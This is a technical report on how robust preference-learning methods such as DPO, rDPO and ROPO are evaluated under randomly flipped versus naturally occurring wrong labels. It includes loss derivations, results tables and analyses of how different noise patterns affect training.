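# Synthetic versus natural label noise in evaluating robust preference learning

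## What is a wrong preference label, and what does a robust method promise?

Preference learning is a way of training AI systems on comparisons. A labeller picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the system more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. Developers of language models use it widely, partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Some labels are wrong because labellers misread, get tired, or are swayed by a long and confident answer. Since about 2023, researchers have published a number of "robust" training methods, which are meant to lose little performance when some of the labels are wrong. The usual test is to take a dataset, swap the labels on a randomly chosen share of the pairs, and measure how well the trained model performs. Real mistakes follow patterns that random swaps lack, so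 a good result may not carry over to real data.

### From a pair of answers to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. The label records which response the annotator preferred. In the standard set-up, the training procedure gets only this one bit about the annotator's judgement, without any reasons. The annotator may be a person or a language model, called an AI judge.

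Most methods connect such labels to quality through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of response 1 winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

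The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older training recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that estimates $r$, by making the observed labels as probable as possible. They then tune the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The tuning problem in the second stage has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term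 that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response labeled the winner and $y_l$ is the one labeled the loser. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy. The score $s(y)$ is the one implied by the model's own probabilities, without the term that cancelled. The margin $m$ measures how far training has raised the winner's probability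 relative to the loser's. A large positive margin gives a small loss, so training pushes the margin up.

This loss makes no allowance for mistaken labels, and its gradient makes the problem worse. Each pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.12 if the model agrees with the label by a margin of 2, and 0.88, about seven times as large, if it disagrees by the same margin. The weighting is sensible when labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the model's errors, but a wrong label then pushes strongly against a ranking that the model had right. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points to this weighting as a way in which DPO may amplify noise. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes DPO as a standard objective for training on fixed preference datasets, so the weakness is relevant to much current practice.

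### Wrong compared with what?

A label is wrong when it contradicts the reference label, which is the one a study treats as correct. (The "reference model" in the DPO loss is unrelated.) The reference label may come from an expert, a consensus of several annotators, or a checkable answer such as the solution to a sum. The noise rate is the share of pairs whose label contradicts the reference. People have little reason to dispute the reference label for arithmetic, but they have more for the necklaces.

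The noise rate depends on whose preference counts as correct. Suppose three annotators label the necklace pair, and two of them prefer the short answer. If the majority is the reference, one label is wrong and the noise rate is 33%. If the reference is an expert who thinks a gift-buyer needs the detail, two are wrong and the rate is 67%. If each annotator is the authority on his or her own taste, no label is wrong and the rate is zero.

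Disagreements like this are common. Leaving aside pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the better response in roughly 39% of MultiPref pairs, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair. They sorted samples of the disagreements by hand and traced most to taste or vague prompts rather than annotators' mistakes. How much detail a response should give played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves "error" for labels assigned for an invalid reason: sloppiness, misread instructions, or a fault in the interface. By that standard, the lone annotator who wanted the long answer made no error, although the label would count as one against a majority-vote reference.

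An annotator may sometimes have no real preference for a label to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion. They also argue that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so the three are measuring different things. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A consensus reference therefore depends on which annotators are included, and noise rates from two studies are comparable only if they are measured against comparable references.

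Ties also fit the definition badly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that an interface without a "same" button forces annotators to choose arbitrarily between tied responses. If the reference verdict is a tie, neither label reverses it, but either one trains the model on a difference that doesn't exist.

The Bradley–Terry model already includes chance, so a labeller who follows it exactly will pick the lower-scored response 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats the labeller's random choice as the true preference and adds label flips on top of it. A study that takes its reference labels from the ranking of a gold reward model (one treated as the source of correct preferences) would count every choice of the lower-scored response as an error. Both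 conventions are defensible, but they give different noise rates for the same data.

### Slips, close calls and habits

Under uniform flips, every label has the same probability of being reversed, as when an annotator's finger slips on one pair in twenty, whatever is on the screen. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write that probability as $\varepsilon$ and require it to be below one half, since at one half the labels would carry no information.

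A teacher will often misrank two essays of nearly equal merit, but almost never a brilliant essay and a hopeless one. Margin-dependent errors like these become more likely as the two responses get closer in quality, without favouring any feature of the responses. Im and Li (2025) formalize this in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* If the true scores differ by $\Delta$, the labeller prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\omega$ represents the labeller's uncertainty. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the Bradley–Terry model. With $\omega = 2$, a labeller errs on 12% of pairs that differ by 4 and on 45% of pairs that differ by 0.4. A larger $\omega$ moves the error rate for every pair closer to 50%, but the rate is always highest for the closest pairs.

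An annotator in a hurry may read length as a sign of effort and choose the 356-word necklace answer without finishing it. Such errors are systematic because they consistently favour a feature such as length, position or style. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful among the common sources of error in preference data, and Cho and colleagues add confident wording and the biases of AI judges. Over a large dataset, slips that favour long answers and slips that favour short ones roughly cancel out, but a habit of choosing the long answer does not, and a model can learn to treat length as quality.

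Real labellers presumably do all of these things, in proportions that vary with the task. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference errors are typically "instance-dependent", meaning that their probability varies with the item, while many methods assume uniform rates. That term covers both the teacher's close calls and the hurried annotator's habit, but only the habit gives the model a false rule to learn.

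In this report, synthetic noise means errors that an experimenter adds on purpose, and natural noise means errors that human annotators or AI judges make while labelling. Synthetic noise is usually uniform, but an experimenter can also flip labels to favour longer responses. Some papers use "synthetic" differently. Rafailov and colleagues use "synthetic preference data" for data labelled by a language model, though the model's labelling mistakes count as natural noise here. Zhang and colleagues use "synthetic preference datasets" for data with simulated disagreements between users.

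### What the methods do, and what they guarantee

Four approaches recur in published comparisons. Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO), trains the model towards, say, 90% confidence in each label by mixing in a small share of the loss for the opposite label. Loss correction, used in robust DPO (rDPO) by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes the flip rate is known and changes the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which reweights pairs so that those whose labels fit the current model worse count less. ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, filters out the pairs with the highest loss and trains on the rest mainly with a bounded loss, which levels off when the model strongly contradicts a label.

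Newer methods also try to repair labels. PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, blends the losses for a correct, a reversed and a tied label for each pair. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, keeps most labels at full weight and can fully reverse a label that is strongly contradicted.

Luo and colleagues compare the mathematical guarantees behind these methods, which are narrower than the word "robust" suggests. The guarantee for rDPO bounds the trained model's error when the flip rate is known, but in practice Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune that rate by cross-validation. The guarantee for Dr. DPO bounds a worst-case risk. ROPO is guaranteed to converge, but not necessarily to the right answer. The theorem for RW-DPO goes further. It shows that, in a simplified linear model, the method finds flips that depend on the content of the pair if their margin is large enough. But it assumes that the initial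 fit already points in the correct direction, which heavy systematic error could prevent.

No method can promise to find every wrong label. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true scores, and started from even odds that a label was flipped, would be wrong about whether it was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the score difference. This probability is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3.

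Dr. DPO, ROPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO all use the model's disagreement with a label as evidence against the label. This is reasonable when errors are scattered, because the model learns the right ranking from the correct majority and the mistakes stand out. But if thousands of labels favour length, the model may learn to prefer length too, and then the wrong labels fit well while some of the correct ones look suspicious. cDPO and rDPO don't single out bad pairs, but they apply one error rate to all pairs, whereas a biased labeller's error rate varies between pairs. These are reasons for doubt, not findings, and how much they matter depends on how strong the patterns in real labels are. Experiments are needed to show whether a method that outperforms others under uniform flips also does so under real labellers' errors.

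## How do studies add random errors, and what do they report?

In most papers on robust methods, researchers run the random-flip test in much the same way. They treat the labels of a public preference dataset as correct, flip the labels on a random share of the training pairs, and train every method on the same corrupted copy.

### The recipe

Cho and colleagues' tests of PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, are a typical recent example. The main tests use UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs whose labels come from an AI judge's ratings. The researchers take those labels as given, then independently swap the two responses in each training pair with probability $\eta$, repeating this for $\eta$ = 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. Every method uses the same random seed, so at a given rate they all train on the same swapped pairs. They also share the same starting model, optimizer and number of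 passes through the data, which leaves the training objective as the main difference.

Researchers usually report either reward accuracy or a win rate. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out test pairs on which the trained model's ranking of the two responses matches the label. It takes little compute to measure, because the model only has to score existing text. A win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's new answers to an opponent's answers to the same prompts. Cho and colleagues report win rates, with a separate reward model as the judge. Some of their results are shown below for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Vicuna, a set of 80 test prompts. The opponent is a DPO model trained on the labels without any added flips, so a score of 50 means that a method trained on corrupted data does as well as DPO trained on the original data.

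| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With only 80 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of five or six points. PLC-DPO's apparent improvement as flips increase from 10% to 20% could therefore be due to chance, but its 35-point lead over rDPO at 30% flips is far too large for chance to explain.

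How to read such figures depends on the opponent. In another test, Cho and colleagues used Nectar-60k, a dataset they consider comparatively clean, and compared each method with a DPO model trained on the same corrupted labels. ROPO's average win rate was 26% with no added flips and 69% with 30% added flips. The win rate probably rose because the extra errors made the DPO model worse, not because they helped ROPO. A method can therefore lose badly to plain DPO on a dataset as published and still beat it easily after errors are added.

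Studies differ slightly in how they add errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps an exact number of pairs instead of drawing a random number for each one. This makes no practical difference in a large dataset. With 60,000 pairs and a rate of 20%, independent draws typically produce within about 100 of the expected 12,000 swaps. A more important difference is that *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them. A random label points the right way about half the time, so "50% noise" in that paper is roughly equivalent to 25% flips elsewhere.

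The protocol is still common. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flip 10, 20 and 40% of the labels in a dataset about safe and unsafe answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports reward accuracies at flip rates from 0 to 40% on HH, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. Both papers take the procedure from the Dr. DPO paper. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses rates of 0, 20 and 40% on three datasets, and Luo and colleagues used 10 to 30% in October 2026. Two years earlier, Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, took the same kind of random flips from the rDPO paper. Reusing a test is understandable because it is the easiest way to compare a new method with older ones.

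### ROPO and the column without added flips

Liang and colleagues ran one of the broader versions of the test in 2024. They trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, on UltraFeedback, on a second dialogue dataset called Alpaca Comparison, and on TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. They altered 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 was the judge. For the dialogue datasets it compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and for TL;DR with the preferred summaries in the test data. These are the win rates for Mistral-7B on two of the datasets (IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss):

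| Method | UltraFeedback 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| IPO | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Across the six combinations of model and dataset, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, while DPO lost between 4 and 22.

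Without added flips, the other robust methods compare less well with DPO. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, rDPO scored almost 4 points below DPO, and cDPO 14 points below. Liang and colleagues took DPO's 90.6 from the published score of another model, Zephyr-7B-β, instead of training their own, so some of the gap may come from differences in training. But they trained DPO themselves for the other five combinations, and rDPO was also behind it at 0% in all five. At 40%, rDPO was ahead of DPO in all six. Some of the margins are under a point, so no single comparison should carry much weight, but the reversal is consistent. A developer who chose between the two methods from the 40% columns would pick rDPO, even though DPO scored higher on the datasets as published.

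ROPO beat DPO by 16 points on TL;DR without any added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset already contained many wrong labels. They may be right, but ROPO also does something that could help on perfectly clean data. After it filters out suspicious pairs, it has the model write new responses to their prompts and uses those responses to build additional training pairs. When the researchers switched this step off for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, ROPO's score with no added flips fell from 91.1 to 89.4, below the borrowed DPO score. At 40% flips, the version without the new responses scored slightly higher, at 88.1 against 87.7. So the loss and the filter seem to account for ROPO's resistance to added flips, while its small lead on the original UltraFeedback labels depends on the additional data.

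### Why reward models look less sensitive

Random flips appear to harm reward models much less than they harm DPO. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports a similar result on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the training labels randomized and 76% with half randomized.

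"Unaffected" overstates how well the models did in the first result. With 30% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, these percentages make the damage look small. For example, a model with a best accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of it would fall to 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. But 79% was the worst case, and in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy.

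As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted probability that the better response wins moved towards 50%. A theorem by Liang and colleagues predicts this for the DPO loss. Accuracy doesn't change until a prediction crosses 50%, so a model that was 90% sure of the right answer and is now 60% sure gets the same score.

But the size of the score differences matters when developers use the scores to tune a language model. The optimal tuned model depends on the scores only through the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so halving every score difference has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to where it started. Unless developers lower $\beta$ to compensate, the language model improves less, even though the reward model's rankings are as good as before.

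Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this shrinkage by training two kinds of reward model on HH with 0 to 50% of the labels swapped at random. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score difference between winner and loser halved at a swap rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

Swapping labels also changes the rankings, so smaller differences can't be the whole explanation. With 10% swaps, about 11% of the preferences reversed, even though accuracy hardly changed. Presumably some of these reversals corrected wrong answers and largely offset the ones that introduced errors. Reversals matter more when a developer uses the reward model to choose among many candidates. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, let the corrupted reward models pick the best, and scored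 the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The picks got steadily worse as the swap rate rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not have changed the picks. The corrupted reward models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

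Random swaps can apparently also give a reward model a systematic bias, in this case toward longer responses. The correlation between the model's scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that rate the labels contain no information about quality, and the model seems to have relied on a superficial feature instead.

Part of the contrast between reward models and language models comes from the units used to report results. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a language model with DPO on HH and compared it with the same model before preference training. Its win rate was 58.2% without added flips, 56.8% with 10%, 53.0% with 30% and 50.6% with 50%. An untrained copy would score 50%, so preference training added about 8 points without flips, and 30% flips removed about 5 of those, or almost two thirds. The damage grew when the study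 repeated the training with new responses and new flips in each round. After three rounds, the win rate was 63.9% without flips and 53.2% with 30%. Accuracy as a share of its peak and a win rate against a near-equal opponent are very different scales, so comparing them does not show exactly how much sooner one kind of model fails.

### Why researchers use it

The most obvious advantage of random flips is that an experimenter can set the added error rate to exactly 20%, then to 40%, and change nothing else. Natural errors don't allow this, because an experimenter can't make annotators err at a chosen rate while still making their usual kinds of mistakes.

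The experimenter also knows which labels the procedure changed, and can check whether a method finds them. Among the fifth of TL;DR pairs with the highest loss, Liang and colleagues found that 60% were flipped under ROPO's loss and about 34% under DPO's. Cho and colleagues did a similar check after flipping 20% of the labels. PLC-DPO gave the hypothesis that a label was reversed an average weight of 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Such evidence is more direct than a win rate, which could improve for many reasons.

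Random flips also satisfy rDPO's assumption of a single flip rate, so the experiment fairly tests whether the method works as derived. Liang and colleagues give another argument for this simple kind of noise. In image classification, annotators may mistake wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves, in which case a separate error rate for each class is more realistic. In a preference pair, the two classes are "the first response wins" and "the second response wins", and swapping the responses turns one into the other. This argument rules out error rates that depend only on the class, but not errors that depend on what the responses contain, such as those caused by a preference for the longer one.

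Finally, the test needs no annotators and only a few lines of code. Cho and colleagues report that tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took about eight hours on two workstation graphics cards. Having experts relabel 64,000 pairs would take much more work.

These are good reasons to use random flips to check that a method works as its derivation implies. Some papers also use random flips to stand in for real annotation errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* calls random flipping a standard protocol and says the flips represent the noisy, subjective and contradictory annotations of the real world. Kong and colleagues name annotators' biases as a source of wrong labels, but simulate wrong labels with unbiased flips. Neither paper's random-flip experiment can show that replacing real errors with random flips is harmless.

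### The errors that were already there

The protocol treats the original labels as clean, which they are not. Suppose that a share $r$ of the labels is wrong before the experiment starts, and that the experimenter then swaps each label with probability $e$, independently of whether it is right. A label can end up wrong in two ways. Either it was wrong and the experimenter left it alone, or it was right and the experimenter swapped it. The total error rate is

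$$r(1-e) + (1-r)e = r + e - 2re$$

The last term is there because swapping a wrong label repairs it. Take $r$ = 25%, which lies within the range of 20 to 40% that Liang and colleagues cite for preference data. In every 100 pairs, the usual three columns then contain:

| Label of the column | Original errors that remain | Original errors repaired | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
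| 0% | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 40% | 15 | 10 | 30 | 45 |

Going from the "0%" column to the "40%" column raises the true error rate by only 20 points, from 25% to 45%, and no column shows how a method would perform on clean data. A method whose results hardly decline across the table handles 45% errors about as well as 25%. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the method handles 40% errors as well as none.

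The hidden errors also affect methods that need to know the error rate. If an experimenter flips 20% of the labels and sets rDPO's rate to 20%, that rate is too low, because 35% of the labels are wrong in total.

Annotation errors already in the data also distort tests of whether a method finds wrong labels. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 35 wrong labels in the middle row, but only 15 of those are among the 20 labels that the experimenter swapped. Judged by the experimenter's records, it would find 75% of the swapped labels, and 57% of its flags would count as false alarms. Cho and colleagues caution that the pairs they left unchanged can contain annotation errors.

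$r$ depends on the dataset and on the reference. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs without added flips, Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, so the figure is not an error rate, but data in a column labelled "0%" probably still contains some wrong labels. Kong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using Golden HH, a version of HH with better answers in place of the original winners. Fu and Xue had a gold reward model label the new responses in their second and third rounds, so $r$ is zero by definition in those rounds if one accepts that model as the reference. Test labels from the same dataset as the training labels can have the same defect, even where a study calls them clean.

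Raising the flip rate makes the data noisier and the noise more uniform. In the example, all the errors in the 0% column are natural. In the 40% column, 30 of the 45 errors are random flips, and the flipping has also corrected 10 natural errors by accident. This complicates the reversal in ROPO's results, where rDPO was behind DPO on the original labels and ahead of it at 40%. rDPO may have benefited from the higher error rate or from the larger share of uniform errors, which are the kind it assumes. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both quantities rise together.

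## What do uniform flips do to the learning problem that other errors do not?

Uniform flips are an unusually mild kind of error because they make every preference in a dataset look weaker but, as long as the flip rate is below one half, never make the worse response look better. Errors that cluster on particular pairs can make the worse response look better on those pairs, even at the same overall noise rate.

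### One equation

Let $q$ be the probability that response 1 wins a comparison before any flips. It is 1 if the better response is beyond dispute, and 0.7 if labellers lean towards response 1 without being unanimous. Some source of error then flips the label with probability $f$. Response 1 is the labelled winner if it won and the label survived, or if it lost and the label flipped, so the observed probability is

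$$p = (1-f)\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2f)\,\big(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The sign of $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$ indicates which response labellers prefer, and its size indicates how strongly. Uniform flips at rate $f$ multiply this difference by $1-2f$. With 20% flips the factor is 0.6, so a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 60% preference becomes 56%. With 40% flips the factor is 0.2, and the same preferences become 58% and 52%. With 50% flips the factor is zero, so every preference becomes 50%. Above that rate the factor is negative, so the preference reverses.

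Uniform flips shrink all preferences towards 50% by the same factor and reverse none of them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, state the same relation but give each pair its own flip probability.

Score differences shrink less evenly than the probabilities. With 20% flips, a true score difference of 1 looks like 0.57, but a difference of 4 looks like only 1.32. No observed probability can exceed 80%, which corresponds to a difference of 1.39, so the strongest preferences shrink the most. A developer can't fully compensate by lowering $\beta$, since that multiplies all differences by the same factor.

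### What "not noise-tolerant" means

Averaged over many labels for the same pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the observed share of wins. Liang and colleagues combine this fact with uniform flips in a theorem about DPO. If the true probability is $q$, the best model under the DPO loss predicts

$$q + (1-2q)\,f$$

which is the equation above in a different arrangement. The prediction differs from the true probability by $2f\,|q - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, so the damage grows in proportion to the flip rate and is largest for the clearest preferences.

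The paper summarizes the theorem by saying that DPO is not noise-tolerant, meaning that flips change the best solution to its loss. Flips move DPO's probabilities towards 50%, but none of them crosses 50% while $f$ is below one half. In the limit of unlimited data, the model therefore ranks each pair as it would have without flips.

The bounded part of ROPO's loss does meet the definition. It equals the probability the model assigns to the labelled loser being better. Averaged over noisy labels, this loss is linear in the model's prediction, so it is lowest when the model predicts 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if $q$ is below. Uniform flips make the slope smaller but don't reverse it, so the solution stays the same. However, that solution keeps only the direction of each preference. Even on clean data, a 51% preference and a 99% preference both become certainties. Liang and colleagues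 keep a small share of the DPO loss in ROPO partly for this reason, since softer predictions might protect minority preferences.

Keeping the direction is enough for some purposes. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, call a reward "rank-preserving" if it orders every pair of responses as the true reward does. They prove that ideal tuning on any such reward produces a model with a higher expected true reward than the starting model. This guarantee is fairly weak, because the improvement could be tiny.

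The result also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, uniform flips can still lower accuracy. In one experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to recognize which digit was larger. With the logistic loss that DPO uses, accuracy fell from 90% without added flips to 58% with 40% flips. With a bounded loss, it fell from 92% to 71%. The flips did not reverse any underlying preference, so the drops in accuracy come from having a limited number of labels. The networks went through the data a hundred times, so they presumably also memorized many of the wrong labels.

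### Undoing the shrinkage, and what it costs

The loss correction in rDPO tries to recover the clean probabilities. If $\mathcal{L}(m)$ is the DPO loss at margin $m$, the loss for the opposite label is $\mathcal{L}(-m)$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues combine them using an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

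If a pair's clean label favours response 1, the training label agrees with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. In the average of the two losses, weighted by these probabilities, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the coefficients of the loss on the clean label add up to $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ therefore leaves the loss on the clean label.

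Another way to describe the correction is that it replaces the observed probability $p$ with the target

$$\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is the flip equation solved for $q$. With 20% flips, a 90% preference appears as 74% in the labels, and the correction turns 74% back into 90%. Label smoothing instead moves the preference further toward 50%, so if cDPO smooths the same labels by 20%, its best prediction is about 64%.

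The cancellation in rDPO happens only on average. For an individual pair, the gradient weight is the DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which adds 0.33 at a 20% flip rate and 2 at 40%. rDPO therefore pushes the model harder than DPO does towards every label, including the wrong ones, and works only if the correct majority outweighs them. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the correct labels that outweigh a wrong one have to come from other, similar pairs.

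Setting the wrong flip rate does limited harm if the flips are uniform. Liang and colleagues note that rDPO is noise-tolerant only when $\varepsilon$ exactly equals the true rate $f$. But by the same algebra, a wrong setting multiplies every preference by $(1-2f)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which changes its strength but not which response is preferred. For example, if the true rate is 35% and the developer assumes 20%, every preference ends up at half its clean strength.

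Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error that remains with a limited dataset. Leaving out constants, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. To keep this bound fixed as flips increase, $n$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That is about 2.8 times the data at 20% flips, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. By this measure, matching 60,000 clean pairs would take about 170,000 pairs at 20% flips and 1.5 million at 40%. The factor is a square because detecting a lean half as large takes about four times as many labels.

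Besides a known flip rate, the simple form of the bound above assumes a "log-linear" model, which for a language model would roughly mean training only the last layer. It also assumes that the starting model's responses vary in every direction the features can measure. For neural networks in general, the bound has another term that does not vanish with more data. Because this is an upper bound, a real model may need less data than these multiples suggest.

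rDPO did well in an experiment close to the theory's assumptions. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a model continue film reviews, used a sentiment classifier to determine the correct preferences, and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. They then flipped labels with a probability of 40% and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO on the unflipped labels also scored 0.99.

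### A guarantee for ordinary losses

Im and Li prove a guarantee for methods that don't correct for label noise, including DPO. In their simplified setting, every prompt has the same two possible responses. The model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the points form two clusters of equal size, one for each correct response. Training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, as it often does in practice.

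If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong response is very likely to stay below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This bound doesn't depend on the flip rate, as long as the rate is below one half by a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Closer to one half, the expected error rises almost linearly to 50%. When the clusters are less tight or less separated, the data needed to tolerate a flip rate $f$ grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2f)^2$, the same factor as for rDPO. Under uniform flips, then, the model can learn which response is preferred without a correction, but the correction helps it learn how strong the preference is.

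The pattern the theorem predicts is more useful than its numerical conditions. The theorem requires a large angle between the clusters, but also limits how large the angle can be for a given $N$. Together, these conditions imply that there must be more than 26 billion training examples. Im and Li's simulations used at most 2,000 and still showed the predicted pattern, so the conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

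The guarantee also holds for margin-dependent errors with a small adjustment, which is unsurprising given the flip equation. An uncertain labeller in Im and Li's model still picks the better response more often than not, even when the comparison is very close, so the flip probability never reaches one half. The wrong labels are also concentrated near the border between the clusters, so the clear cases are mostly labelled correctly.

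### When the flip probability varies

Suppose $f$ differs between pairs but is below one half for all of them. Each preference keeps its direction, but the strengths are no longer comparable. A 95% preference with 40% flips looks like 59%, while a 70% preference with 5% flips looks like 68%, so the weaker preference appears stronger.

This can even change a ranking, because a reward model gives each response a single score. Suppose that, among three answers to one prompt, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 92% of the time. Labellers flip 45% of the labels when comparing A with C but make no other errors, so A's share of wins over C drops to 54%. A still beats both rivals more often than not. But if each comparison occurs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total wins. Out of 100 comparisons with each rival, B has 45 + 90 = 135 wins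 and A has 55 + 54 = 109, so the model puts B first. Uniform flips could not produce this result, because they shrink every total towards the middle by the same factor. Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, which rules out this exact case, but a model that generalizes across prompts may have to make similar compromises.

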